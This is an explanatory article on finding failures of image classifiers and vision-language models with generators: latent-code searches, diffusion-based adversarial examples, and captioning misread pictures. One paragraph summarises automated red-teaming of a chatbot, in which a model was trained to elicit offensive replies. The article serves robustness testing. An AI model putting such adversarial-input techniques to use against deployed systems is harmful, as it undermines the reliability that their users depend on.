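# Testing image recognition systems with a second model that invents new inputs

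## What is tested, and what the second model does

An image recogniser is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, an answer to a question or a choice among options. ResNet-50, an older and widely used recogniser, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It labels flies well, but makes more mistakes when the fly is on a flower, and labels some of those flies as bees. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found this weakness by using a second model to draw flies from written descriptions, without anyone having to suspect flowers in advance. A tester is a model used like this to produce inputs meant to make a recogniser fail.

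### How a recogniser earns its score

Developers start from a large set of pictures with known labels and split it at random. They train the recogniser on one part, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, and hold the other part back as a test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write out what the test measures. Let f be the recogniser and D the source of pictures x with labels y (in statistical terms, a probability distribution). Developers want to know how often f errs on pictures from D:

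$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x) \neq y]$$

They cannot examine every picture that D could supply, so they take the share of errors on the test set S instead:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } S \text{ with } f(x) \neq y}{\text{number of pictures in } S}$$

With 10,000 test pictures, this estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence. But it is an estimate for D, and may not hold for pictures from anywhere else.

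*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The test pictures came from the same source and had the same arrangement, and the network did very well on them. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position. Position, outline and the number of white pixels all separate the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so a score on that test set could not show which of them the network relied on.

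Models can learn similar shortcuts from real photographs. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a model can learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and may then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

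Even a careful copy of a test set can produce a different score. Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set using photographs from the same website and a similar period, with the original labelling instructions, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of classifiers. The ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less, which is the opposite of what would be expected if years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had controlled for image quality, leaving only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The classifiers were therefore less brittle than the 2019 result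 suggested, although the choice of which photographs to keep had a large effect on the score.

Those experiments concern older classifiers, but testing has changed less than the models have. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks for vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) still resemble the supervised training data, with everyday photographs, short English captions and generic questions. Models that do well on these benchmarks may do much worse on charts, medical images or unusual viewpoints.

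### The testing loop

A tester can go on producing pictures that nobody has collected. The work runs in a loop of four steps:

1. The tester proposes an input, for instance a picture of a fly on a flower.
2. The recogniser answers.
3. A true-label judge decides what the correct answer is. The judge may be a group of people, another model, or the program that built the input.
4. The result guides the next proposal.

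If the judge cannot assign a label, the input is invalid and is not counted. The failure rate is the share of valid inputs from a stated source that the recogniser gets wrong. The source has to be stated because the same recogniser will have different failure rates on random images of flies and on images of flies on flowers.

Step 4 distinguishes a tester from a large set of new pictures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that any procedure that doesn't depend on the model under attack amounts to a fixed source of inputs. A developer could sample that source and train on the results. A tester that responds to the recogniser's outputs is harder to prepare for.

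A similar loop was used earlier to test language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Given a one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then fed the results back to the first model. One variant used successful questions as examples for writing more. Another used reinforcement learning to reward the model for drawing offensive replies, which pushed the rate above 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked reliably. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model kept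 the questions about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries. Feedback can therefore produce more failures but fewer different ones, and whoever runs the loop has to choose which to favor.

Their judge only had to decide whether a reply was offensive. A judge for an image recogniser must work out what the picture shows, and no person has labelled a picture that the tester has just invented.

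Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, ran a recent version of the loop on images. Their tester evolves written prompts for an image generator. It begins with 20 prompts for each of ten animals, and over eight generations it recombines and mutates them in favour of those whose pictures a classifier gets wrong. One example asks for "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The quantity to maximise is the failure rate with a single prompt p as the source:

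$$\text{ASR}(p) = \frac{\text{pictures from } p \text{ that the classifier mislabels}}{\text{all pictures from } p}$$

Pictures also get a score for still resembling the intended animal. This score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. On the resulting pictures, CLIP models named the right animal only 38.25% of the time, while SigLIP2, another image-text model, performed best in nearly all of the tests. CLIP both helped score the pictures and was tested on them, which is a weak arrangement unless people also check the labels.

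### Two kinds of adversarial example

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "adversarial example" for any input an attacker designs to cause a model to make a mistake. Much of the earlier research used it only for a slightly altered version of a picture that the model had classified correctly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) formally defines both this narrow kind and a much broader one.

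Let O be the set of pictures that look realistic to people and that people can label. Write o(x) for the label people give to picture x, and f(x) for the recogniser's answer. T is a set of test pictures taken from O, ε is a small number, and the double bars measure the distance between two pictures, for instance the largest change to any pixel. The small-perturbation adversarial examples are then the set

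$$A_p = \{x \in O : \text{there is an } x' \in T \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

In words: x lies very close to a test picture x′ that the recogniser reads correctly, people give both pictures the same label, and the recogniser gets x wrong. The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example drops everything about x′:

$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

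Any picture in A_p must also be in A_u, since the definition of A_p already requires that people's label and the recogniser's answer differ. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign that the recogniser reads correctly. If people still see a stop sign but the recogniser now returns "speed limit", the altered picture belongs to both sets. The attacker might instead make a new stop sign, smaller and in a different typeface, that the recogniser misreads. People still recognise it as a stop sign, so a photograph of it belongs to A_u, but it is outside A_p because it is not close to any picture in the test set.

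Without x′, the correct label has to come from somewhere else. A slightly altered photograph can keep the label of its original, because so small a change can hardly turn a stop sign into something else. Song and colleagues made their pictures from scratch, so they paid online workers to label them. The broad definition also does not require an attacker. A_u includes any everyday photograph that the recogniser misclassifies, whereas Gilmer and colleagues would call such a photograph adversarial only if an adversary had supplied it.

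Gilmer and colleagues also sort attackers by what the situation allows them to do. The most restricted attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. The least restricted may use any input, including noise. Testers that invent pictures mostly work under an intermediate rule, the "content-constrained input", which allows any picture that shows the required content, such as a cat.

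### Three senses of a "new" input

An unseen input is a new example of a kind the recogniser was trained on, such as a photograph from the held-out test set. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the training data, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach or a scan from a new hospital. A tester may also select an input because the recogniser fails on it, and such an input may be of either kind.

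An input can be unseen, out-of-distribution or selected for failure without being the other two. A held-out photograph that the recogniser reads correctly is only unseen. Pictures of cows on beaches, taken without checking any recogniser's output, are out-of-distribution, and the recogniser may do well or badly on them. A training picture that a tester chooses because the recogniser still gets it wrong is selected for failure, but it is neither unseen nor out-of-distribution.

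A search program can find ordinary pictures, within the range of the training data, that an image recogniser gets wrong. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) showed this with computer graphics in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects, choosing the camera position and lighting at random from fixed ranges, so they knew the training distribution exactly. Their search program started from a correctly recognised image and shifted the camera within the training range, looking for a view that the recogniser got wrong. It succeeded in over 71% of cases, with an average change in camera position of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting worked in 42% of cases. These recognisers were mediocre even on random views, with accuracies between 58% and 82% on objects they had trained on, and the percentages should not be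 carried over to current models.

Testers can also select for failure among existing images. ImageNet-A, which Jia and colleagues include in their audit, consists of 7,500 real, unaltered photographs. It includes only those for which ResNet-50 models gave the correct class less than 15% confidence, though people classify about 90% of them correctly. ResNet-50 is bound to do badly on such a collection, so its score does not show how often it fails on photographs in general. CLIP's 38.25% calls for similar caution because the tester had bred the prompts to cause errors.

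### CAPTCHAs as recognition tests

Websites have long used recognition tests to keep out automated programs. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot. In 1999, an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science turned into a contest between voting programs written by students. MIT received 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Yahoo! used a CAPTCHA to stop programs from registering for thousands of free email accounts. Other proposed uses included blocking spam and slowing down programs that guess passwords.

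Yahoo!'s puzzle asked the user to read a distorted word, and von Ahn and colleagues describe the general problem. A program picks an image i with a known label λ(i), applies a random transformation t, and displays t(i). The task is to return λ(i). This is image recognition with distortions that people can easily undo but that are meant to be hard for machines. The program also acts as the true-label judge, because it started with the label. A solver is a recogniser that attempts CAPTCHAs, sometimes with control of a mouse and keyboard. The program's code must be public, and only its random choices stay secret, so that a solver cannot succeed just by obtaining a secret list of answers.

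The test does not have to be perfect. If the best solver passes one puzzle in ten, a site can require two correct answers in a row and cut the solver's chances to one in a hundred, although people then have to solve two as well. Von Ahn and colleagues did not expect any particular puzzle to last. They claimed only that the programs of 2003 could not pass, and they saw some benefit in a CAPTCHA being broken, since it would mean that somebody had solved a useful problem in AI. The site could then switch to a different kind of puzzle. In the testing loop, the CAPTCHA program carries out the first and third steps automatically, and its designers carry out the fourth by hand.

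## Searching an image generator for pictures the classifier misreads

An image generator can start from a label and draw a picture to match. A search program can then use the recogniser's answers to choose what the generator draws next. Song and colleagues built a testing tool of this kind in 2018 for small pictures of digits and faces. The recognisers they tested are now outdated, but later tools have kept much of the design.

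### A generator that takes a label and a code

A class-conditional generator is a function g(z, y) that takes a label y, such as "3", and a latent code z, and returns a picture. The latent code is a list of numbers that determines which picture of that label the generator makes. With the label fixed at "3", one code might give a thin, upright 3 and another a thick, slanted one.

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, turns random codes into pictures, while a second learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The generator is trained to make pictures that the second network mistakes for real. Their version also has an auxiliary classifier, which learns to name the digit in both real and generated pictures. The generator is trained to make this classifier recognize the requested digit, so it learns to draw a 3 when the label is "3".

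A perfect generator could draw every legitimate picture of each digit and nothing else. Finding all the unrestricted adversarial examples for a recogniser f would then mean listing every z and y for which

$$f(g(z, y)) \neq y$$

Real generators sometimes draw a bad 3, or something that isn't a 3 at all, so people still have to check the results.

Searching through codes is far easier than searching through pixels. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^784 forms, almost all of them meaningless noise. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* for their own generator, which describes each picture with a code of only 32 numbers. When they drew codes at random, most of the resulting digits were sharp and matched their labels.

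### Adjusting the code

The search of Song and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Choose a true label, say "3", and a wrong answer, say "8".
2. Draw a random starting code z⁰, taking each of its m numbers from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Generate the picture and calculate a loss, a single number that is low when the picture suits the tester.
4. Work out how the loss would change if each number in the code moved slightly, and move each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
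5. If the recogniser now gives the wrong answer, keep the picture. If not, start again from a new random code.

Step 4 uses the gradient of the loss, which the tester can calculate only with access to the recogniser's weights. The generator's weights stay fixed, whereas some other testers retrain the generator against the recogniser.

The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{label}}$$

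The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count. The fooling term is

$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{true}}))$$

where f(y | x) is the probability that the recogniser gives to answer y for picture x. This term falls as the recogniser becomes surer of the wrong answer. Without it, the search would have no reason to prefer pictures that the recogniser misreads. In a variant that accepts any wrong answer, the term uses whichever wrong label the recogniser currently finds most likely.

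The closeness term keeps the code near its random starting point:

$$L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \delta,\ 0\}$$

Each number in the code can move up to a small margin δ from its starting value, with a penalty only for movement beyond that. Song and colleagues added this penalty for variety, because without it the search might arrive at the same picture of a 3 wherever it began. The penalty also makes the search less likely to reach unusual codes, which generators tend to turn into poor pictures.

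The label term uses the auxiliary classifier, c, as a stand-in for a person:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log c(y_{\text{true}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{true}}))$$

This term rises if the auxiliary classifier, c, stops classifying the picture as a 3. Without the term, the easiest way to make the recogniser, f, output "8" may be to generate a picture of an 8. The term helps only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test.

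An example with invented numbers shows how the three terms are used in one step. It starts from a 3 and moves towards an 8, a plausible pair because a classifier can mistake a noisy 3 for an 8, as Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) point out in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. The code has two numbers and starts at (0.40, −1.10), with δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1. The classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.05. The slope of the loss is −3 for the first number and 0 for the second, so a step of size 0.1 changes only the first number, to 0.40 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.70. The ends of the 3 now curl in slightly, and the probability of "8" rises to 0.60. The last row of the table shows a code much further along the same line, where the loops have closed.

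| Code | Recogniser: "8" | Auxiliary classifier: "3" | Fooling | Closeness × 2 | Label | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, −1.10) | 0.05 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| (0.70, −1.10) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| (1.60, −1.10) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 3.91 | 5.02 |

With all three terms, the middle code has the lowest loss because its picture is still a 3 but the recogniser labels it "8". With the fooling term alone, the last code would have the lowest loss, but its picture is an 8, so the recogniser's label would be correct.

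Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 in all their tests on handwritten digits, and to 100 for house numbers and faces. For the digits, they therefore relied on the closeness term and the generator's training to preserve the label. These can be enough, as in the toy example, where the totals without the label term are 3.00, 0.71 and 1.11, and the middle code still has the lowest.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, provide some evidence that staying near typical codes keeps pictures valid. They used StyleGAN2, a later GAN, and pulled each code w towards the average code w̄:

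$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 test pictures at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. At ψ = 0.5 they accepted 17, and the pictures were more alike. On pictures of clothes, people already accepted 23 of 25 at ψ = 1, which left little room for improvement. With samples this small, the best value of ψ is uncertain.

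### The test on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues ran the search against two classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built one, and Kolter and Wong built the other. Both came with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that, for a given picture, changing its pixels by up to 0.1 each (on a scale from 0 to 1) cannot make the classifier get it wrong. The Kolter and Wong classifier had certificates for 94.2% of the test digits, so an attacker limited to such changes would succeed on at most 5.8% of them. The limit for the other classifier was 35.0%.

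For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 pictures of each digit, accepting any wrong answer from the classifier. Five paid online workers labelled each picture or marked it as showing no legitimate digit, and the majority decided. In a trial on real MNIST digits, the majority had agreed with the known label 99.6% of the time. For the pictures from the search, it agreed with the intended digit 86.6% of the time for the Raghunathan classifier and 88.8% for the Kolter and Wong classifier.

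The two percentages are the share of kept pictures that people labelled as intended, not the classifiers' failure rates. The search kept a picture only if the classifier gave it a label other than the intended one, so both classifiers scored zero by design. The remaining 11% to 13% may include pictures that the generator drew wrongly and the classifier read correctly. The digit 1 had the lowest shares, with people labelling only 48.3% and 57.3% of its pictures as intended. A 1 is usually a single stroke and easy to identify, so the search may have had to distort it until people couldn't recognise it either.

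The 5.8% and 88.8% figures also measure different things, so they don't show that the attack raised the success rate from one to the other. The 5.8% is a certified limit on the share of real test digits that an attacker could alter to fool the classifier, while the 88.8% is a share of pictures that had already fooled it. Song and colleagues show that there are thousands of readable digits that these classifiers misread, but not how common such digits are.

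Another of their experiments comes closer to answering it. They made pictures to fool a different network, trained on small-change attacks, and tested the two certified classifiers on the pictures that people labelled as intended. The Raghunathan classifier misread 22.9% and the Kolter and Wong classifier 15.7%, compared with 4.2% and 1.8% of ordinary test digits. So most of the pictures that fooled the first network did not fool the other two, although they were clearly harder than ordinary digits.

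The certificates remain valid despite these results, because each one covers only a small region around one existing picture, and the generator's digits lie outside those regions. For the same reason, they do not apply to a 3 that somebody draws from scratch. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) similarly argues that training more recent classifiers to resist small changes does not make their category boundaries match people's.

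Song and colleagues also tried an ordinary pixel attack with larger changes. With changes of up to 0.31, the attack fooled the Raghunathan classifier 86.0% of the time, but the pictures looked obviously altered. When people saw one next to a real digit, they picked out the fake in 92.9% of cases. They picked out the generator's pictures less often, in 76.8% of cases, but still more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

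The pictures were also less novel than the term "unrestricted" suggests. Song and colleagues trained the generator on all of MNIST, including the test digits, and the classifiers had been trained on the training portion of the same dataset. The generated pictures were new, but they were the same kind of pictures as the training data. Similarly, a generator trained only on ordinary stop signs is unlikely to draw one in a new typeface. The search makes awkward digits turn up more often, which is enough to cause errors.

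### Other things to search, and other ways in

The method of Byun and colleagues requires less access to the recogniser because it does not use gradients. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture into a code and another rebuilds the picture from it. The search moves a group of candidate codes around the latent space, towards the best ones found so far. A code scores well if it is near the centre of the space and the recogniser's output for its picture is uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, they run the recogniser repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random, so they still need some control over the model.

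They also compared the search with plain random sampling, and the search came off badly. Each method had to find 1,000 handwritten digits that the classifier misread:

| | Search | Random codes |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,324 | 300,256 |
| Time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s |
| Valid on human inspection | 310 | 663 |

The search needed about a ninetieth as many pictures as random sampling, but measuring uncertainty is slow, and favouring uncertain cases led the search to unclear digits. Random sampling found twice as many valid failures in a third of the time. The random column also indicates that, without a search, about one picture in 300 is a failure. The same classifier misread 0.85% of real held-out digits, or about one in 118, so the generator's typical digits were probably easier than real ones. Testing a recogniser on random samples from a generator may therefore make it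 look better than it is.

Gradients make the search much faster. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues tested classifiers for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Their autoencoder describes each sign with a code of 16 numbers. The search starts from a random code and takes 20 steps, changing each number by at most 0.5 in total. This hard limit replaces the penalty that Song and colleagues used. The search produced 86,000 pictures in about seven minutes. One classifier misread 7.8% of the pictures from random codes and 75.9% after the search. For a better classifier, the share rose from 1.7% to 44.2%.

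Unlike the MNIST percentages, these figures count every attempt, including those that failed to fool the classifier. But Speth and colleagues treated the label they gave the generator as correct and don't describe any check by people, so some of the pictures counted as misread may be badly drawn signs. The results by sign are at least plausible. Only 2.6% of the "No Entry" pictures and 15.8% of the "Stop" pictures fooled the first classifier, and both signs have a distinctive design. The share was 99.9% for "Bicycles Crossing". Results were generally worse for signs with few training examples.

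Speth and colleagues also tested whether the search would find a planted fault. They trained a classifier on wrong labels for many of the signs with bright surroundings. About 1,000 of 2,000 "No Passing" pictures made from random codes had bright surroundings, and the search raised this modestly, to about 1,200. When they grouped the hardest pictures from a similar faulty classifier by their codes, one large group closely matched the planted fault. They acknowledge that the method can find only failures whose elements appear in the training data. It also needs a generator that can draw the subject. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, their autoencoder produced only blurred pictures, so they could not run the test.

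Text-to-image models remove much of that limit because they can draw almost anything. *SD-NAE* (2023) describes a search with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. For the prompt "A high-quality image of cat", the search keeps the starting noise fixed and changes the list of numbers that represents the word "cat". It follows gradients from a ResNet-50 classifier until the classifier labels the picture as something else. The search keeps the changes small to try to ensure that the picture still shows a cat.

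The experiment covered ten easily recognised classes, including broccoli, gorillas and forklifts, with 20 starting pictures each. The classifier initially read all 200 correctly. Within 20 steps, the search fooled it in 43.5% of runs. Changing the representation of the whole sentence worked in 20% of runs, and changing the starting noise, which is closest to what Song and colleagues did, worked in only 10%. *SD-NAE* suggests two reasons for these lower rates. Gradients may weaken as they pass back through the many noise-removal steps, and changes to the whole sentence may be spread over words that have little effect on the picture. The pictures that fooled the classifier differed from the originals in colour, background, pose and viewing angle. The researchers themselves judged the pictures and found some of them absurd. Each picture took about a minute, compared with five thousandths of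 a second for a traffic sign.

Some testers look for the boundary between two classes. Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), mixes the StyleGAN codes of pictures from two classes and looks for the blend at which the classifier changes its answer. It needs only the classifier's outputs. Merabishvili and colleagues built their experiment on Mimicry. Pictures near a boundary can also be ambiguous to people, which may be why they rejected more than half of the digits when there was no pull towards the average. A blend also changes many features at once, so a developer cannot tell which one caused the error. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) addresses this with a tool that changes one visual feature at a time.

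### Newer generators and vision-language models

A diffusion model removes noise in many steps, and at each one a tester can use the recogniser's gradient to steer the picture towards a misreading. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) argues that this often produces an ordinary picture with a tiny, invisible disturbance, as in older small-change attacks. Because such disturbances rarely still work after the picture is rotated or cropped, the method averages the gradient over several transformed versions of it. It also steers the picture towards a mixture of the true class and the wrong one, so that it picks up visible features of the wrong class. The paper reports about the same success as earlier methods on the classifier that supplied the gradients, and much more on other classifiers. If several classifiers misread the same picture, the error is less likely to be specific to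 one of them.

Pictures altered through a generator can still look unnatural. In a study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged whether pictures were original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched pictures original, but only 19.0% of those that the paper's own method had altered through a latent space. For pictures altered by DiffAttack, a competing method, the figure was 57.0%.

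*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) applied the approach to vision-language models. The researchers asked a model "Can you see a dining table in this image?" and searched for pictures without a table that made it answer "Yes". One part of their loss falls as the model gives "Yes" a higher probability, and the other rises if a separate object detector finds a table. The second part serves the same purpose as Song and colleagues' label term. The search starts from written prompts and changes the numbers that guide a fast diffusion model.

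Augustin and colleagues use each generated picture to find similar real photographs in a collection of billions, and keep those where the model answers "Yes" and the detector finds nothing. Using real photographs largely answers the complaint that the failures are artefacts of the generator. Across 380 kinds of object, the search led to 221,700 such photographs for PaliGemma, a small open model, while the written prompts alone led to 99,300. Some of the errors are hard to guess in advance, such as PaliGemma reporting a leopard in photographs of beads. The photograph counts are not failure rates, since the method discards every photograph the model gets right.

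| Tester | What it searches | Access to the recogniser | Who or what decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Code of a GAN | Weights | Five paid workers |
| Byun and colleagues | Code of an autoencoder | Outputs, with parts switched off | A person accepts or rejects |
| Speth and colleagues | Code of an autoencoder | Weights | The label given to the generator |
| *SD-NAE* | Numbers for one word of a prompt | Weights | The researchers |
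| Merabishvili and colleagues | Blends of GAN codes | Outputs | Automatic filter, then people |
| Augustin and colleagues | Numbers that guide a diffusion model | Weights | Object detector |

Outsiders cannot run a gradient search directly on a model offered only as an online service, because they do not have its weights. They can instead use a search that relies only on the model's outputs, as in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). That search moves the code of an existing picture slightly towards examples of other classes. Across five datasets and ten classifiers, it exposed more faults than earlier searches of latent spaces. Or outsiders can search on an open model and try the results on others. The photographs that Augustin and colleagues found also misled seven further vision-language models, including the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B.

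## Describing test images in words for a text-to-image model

A search over latent codes finds a picture that the recogniser misclassifies, but the developer still has to guess what caused the error. With a text-to-image model, a tester can describe test images in words and report a description such as "a fly on a flower". The developer can then check that description on new pictures and use it to collect more training data.

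### From misread pictures to a sentence

Wiles and colleagues built their tester from two existing models: Imagen, which draws pictures from written prompts, and Flamingo, which writes captions for pictures. The tester needs only the recogniser's answers, not its weights. For the label "fly", it works as follows:

1. Generate many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and run the recogniser on them. The share it gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
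2. Sort the errors by the wrong label that the recogniser gave. Similar-looking errors can also go into groups, which saves work later.
3. Caption the errors in a few short sentences. The captioning model has to continue the original prompt, so the word "fly" stays in every caption. Three captions written by hand show it the style.
4. Generate new pictures from a caption and measure the failure rate again.
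5. If the rate has gone up, shorten the caption. Try each of its sentences alone with the original prompt, keep the most promising one, and drop the adjectives.

One caption for the flies mentioned a blurred green background, a fly in focus and a yellow flower. Step 5 shortened this to "it is on a flower".

For a recogniser f and a true label y, a description d counts as a discovered failure if

$$\Pr_{x \sim p(x \mid d,\, y)}[f(x) \neq y] \; > \; \Pr_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}[f(x) \neq y]$$

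The left side of the inequality is the failure rate on pictures of y that fit the description, and the right side is the failure rate on pictures of y in general. The new pictures in step 4 are essential because any caption of a misclassified picture will mention some details, whether or not they contributed to the error. A second version replaces f(x) ≠ y with a specific wrong answer, such as f(x) = "bee".

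The recogniser was a ResNet-50. Wiles and colleagues picked three labels at random and, for each, chose one wrong answer to study. They counted an error only if the true label was missing from the recogniser's top three answers, and they ignored confusions between closely related labels.

| Prompt | Any error | Chosen wrong answer | Pictures generated to find 20 with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
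| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee: 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee: 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 1.73% | 1,200 |

The added words made errors six to nine times as common, and made flies about 500 times as likely to be classified as bees. ResNet-50 appears to make the fly errors because it treats a flower as a sign of a bee, while its crayfish errors seem to come from failing to distinguish the subject of the picture from other objects.

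All of these rates are low compared with those on real photographs. On the ImageNet test set, the same recogniser failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates more typical examples than those in real photographs, so the useful result is the increase in the failure rate from one prompt to the other.

### The cost of a rare error

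If an error occurs at rate r, a tester needs about k/r pictures to collect k examples of it. For 20 flies misread as bees, the two prompts require

$$\frac{20}{0.000014} \approx 1.4 \text{ million} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20}{0.0072} \approx 2{,}800$$

Specifying the flower reduces the number of pictures needed by more than 99%, but someone has to know about the flower first. Wiles and colleagues had decided in advance to look for flies mistaken for bees, so they had to generate 1.4 million pictures to get their first 20 errors. A developer who would accept any wrong answer could collect 20 errors from about 4,200 pictures of flies (20/0.0048), and then caption the misclassified pictures.

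Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of a rate, to within about 45% either way at 95% confidence. That is enough to establish a 500-fold difference, but not a small one. In a separate test on flies and crayfish, Wiles and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times for each prompt, and the increases were very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Do the failures hold outside Imagen?

Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, higher than any of the three baseline failure rates in the table, so some of the baseline errors may be pictures that the recogniser labelled correctly. Flowers could make Imagen's errors more common, since a generator trained on many photographs of bees on flowers may draw a bee when prompted for a fly.

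Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with two other generators, using 30 pictures per prompt. With DALL·E 2, the recogniser labelled nine of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the plain flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as chain-link fences, but none of the plain crayfish. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from four to 16 for crayfish but only from one to two for flies. Results for the plain pictures also differed between generators. The recogniser named only 18 of DALL·E 2's 30 plain flies correctly, although this count seems to use the stricter test of counting only its first answer.

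They also ran the recogniser on 30 photographs from Google Images for each query. It labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees but none of the ordinary flies, and four of the crayfish in nets as fences but none of the ordinary crayfish. These numbers are small, but the differences are in the same direction.

A larger check covered 36 other confusions, with 100 photographs per query and five separately trained ResNet-50s. The models labelled flying robins as hummingbirds 10.31% of the time, compared with 1.10% for robins in general. But for 30 of the 36, the expected confusion never occurred with either query. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to having too few photographs, which is plausible for the rarer errors. It is a poor explanation for white, fluffy feather boas, which the recogniser had labelled as Maltese dogs in 41.67% of Imagen's pictures. A hundred real photographs should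 have produced at least a few such errors. Either the search returned boas unlike Imagen's, or the error depends on how Imagen draws them.

Newer classifiers had the same weakness with flies, but to a lesser degree. A vision transformer, ViT-B/32, was about 114 times as likely to label a fly as a bee when the fly was on a flower, and the more accurate ViT-B/8 was 13.5 times as likely. The error rates were only 0.023% for ViT-B/32 and 0.0027% for ViT-B/8, so the bias in ViT-B/8 would rarely matter.

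To produce many failures, Wiles and colleagues captioned the hard photographs in ImageNet-A and generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption. They kept 12,332 that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, misclassified 78% of them, and models pretrained on a larger dataset misclassified 39% to 53%. These rates indicate that many of the errors are not specific to one network, although badly drawn pictures would also fool every network.

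### Choosing which descriptions to try

A developer can also start from a list of conditions that the recogniser is likely to meet, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether a ViT-B/16 classifier could tell that a picture showed a dog. They described each picture by weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, which gave 4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,344 combinations, or 1,032 after they removed impossible ones such as a sunny night.

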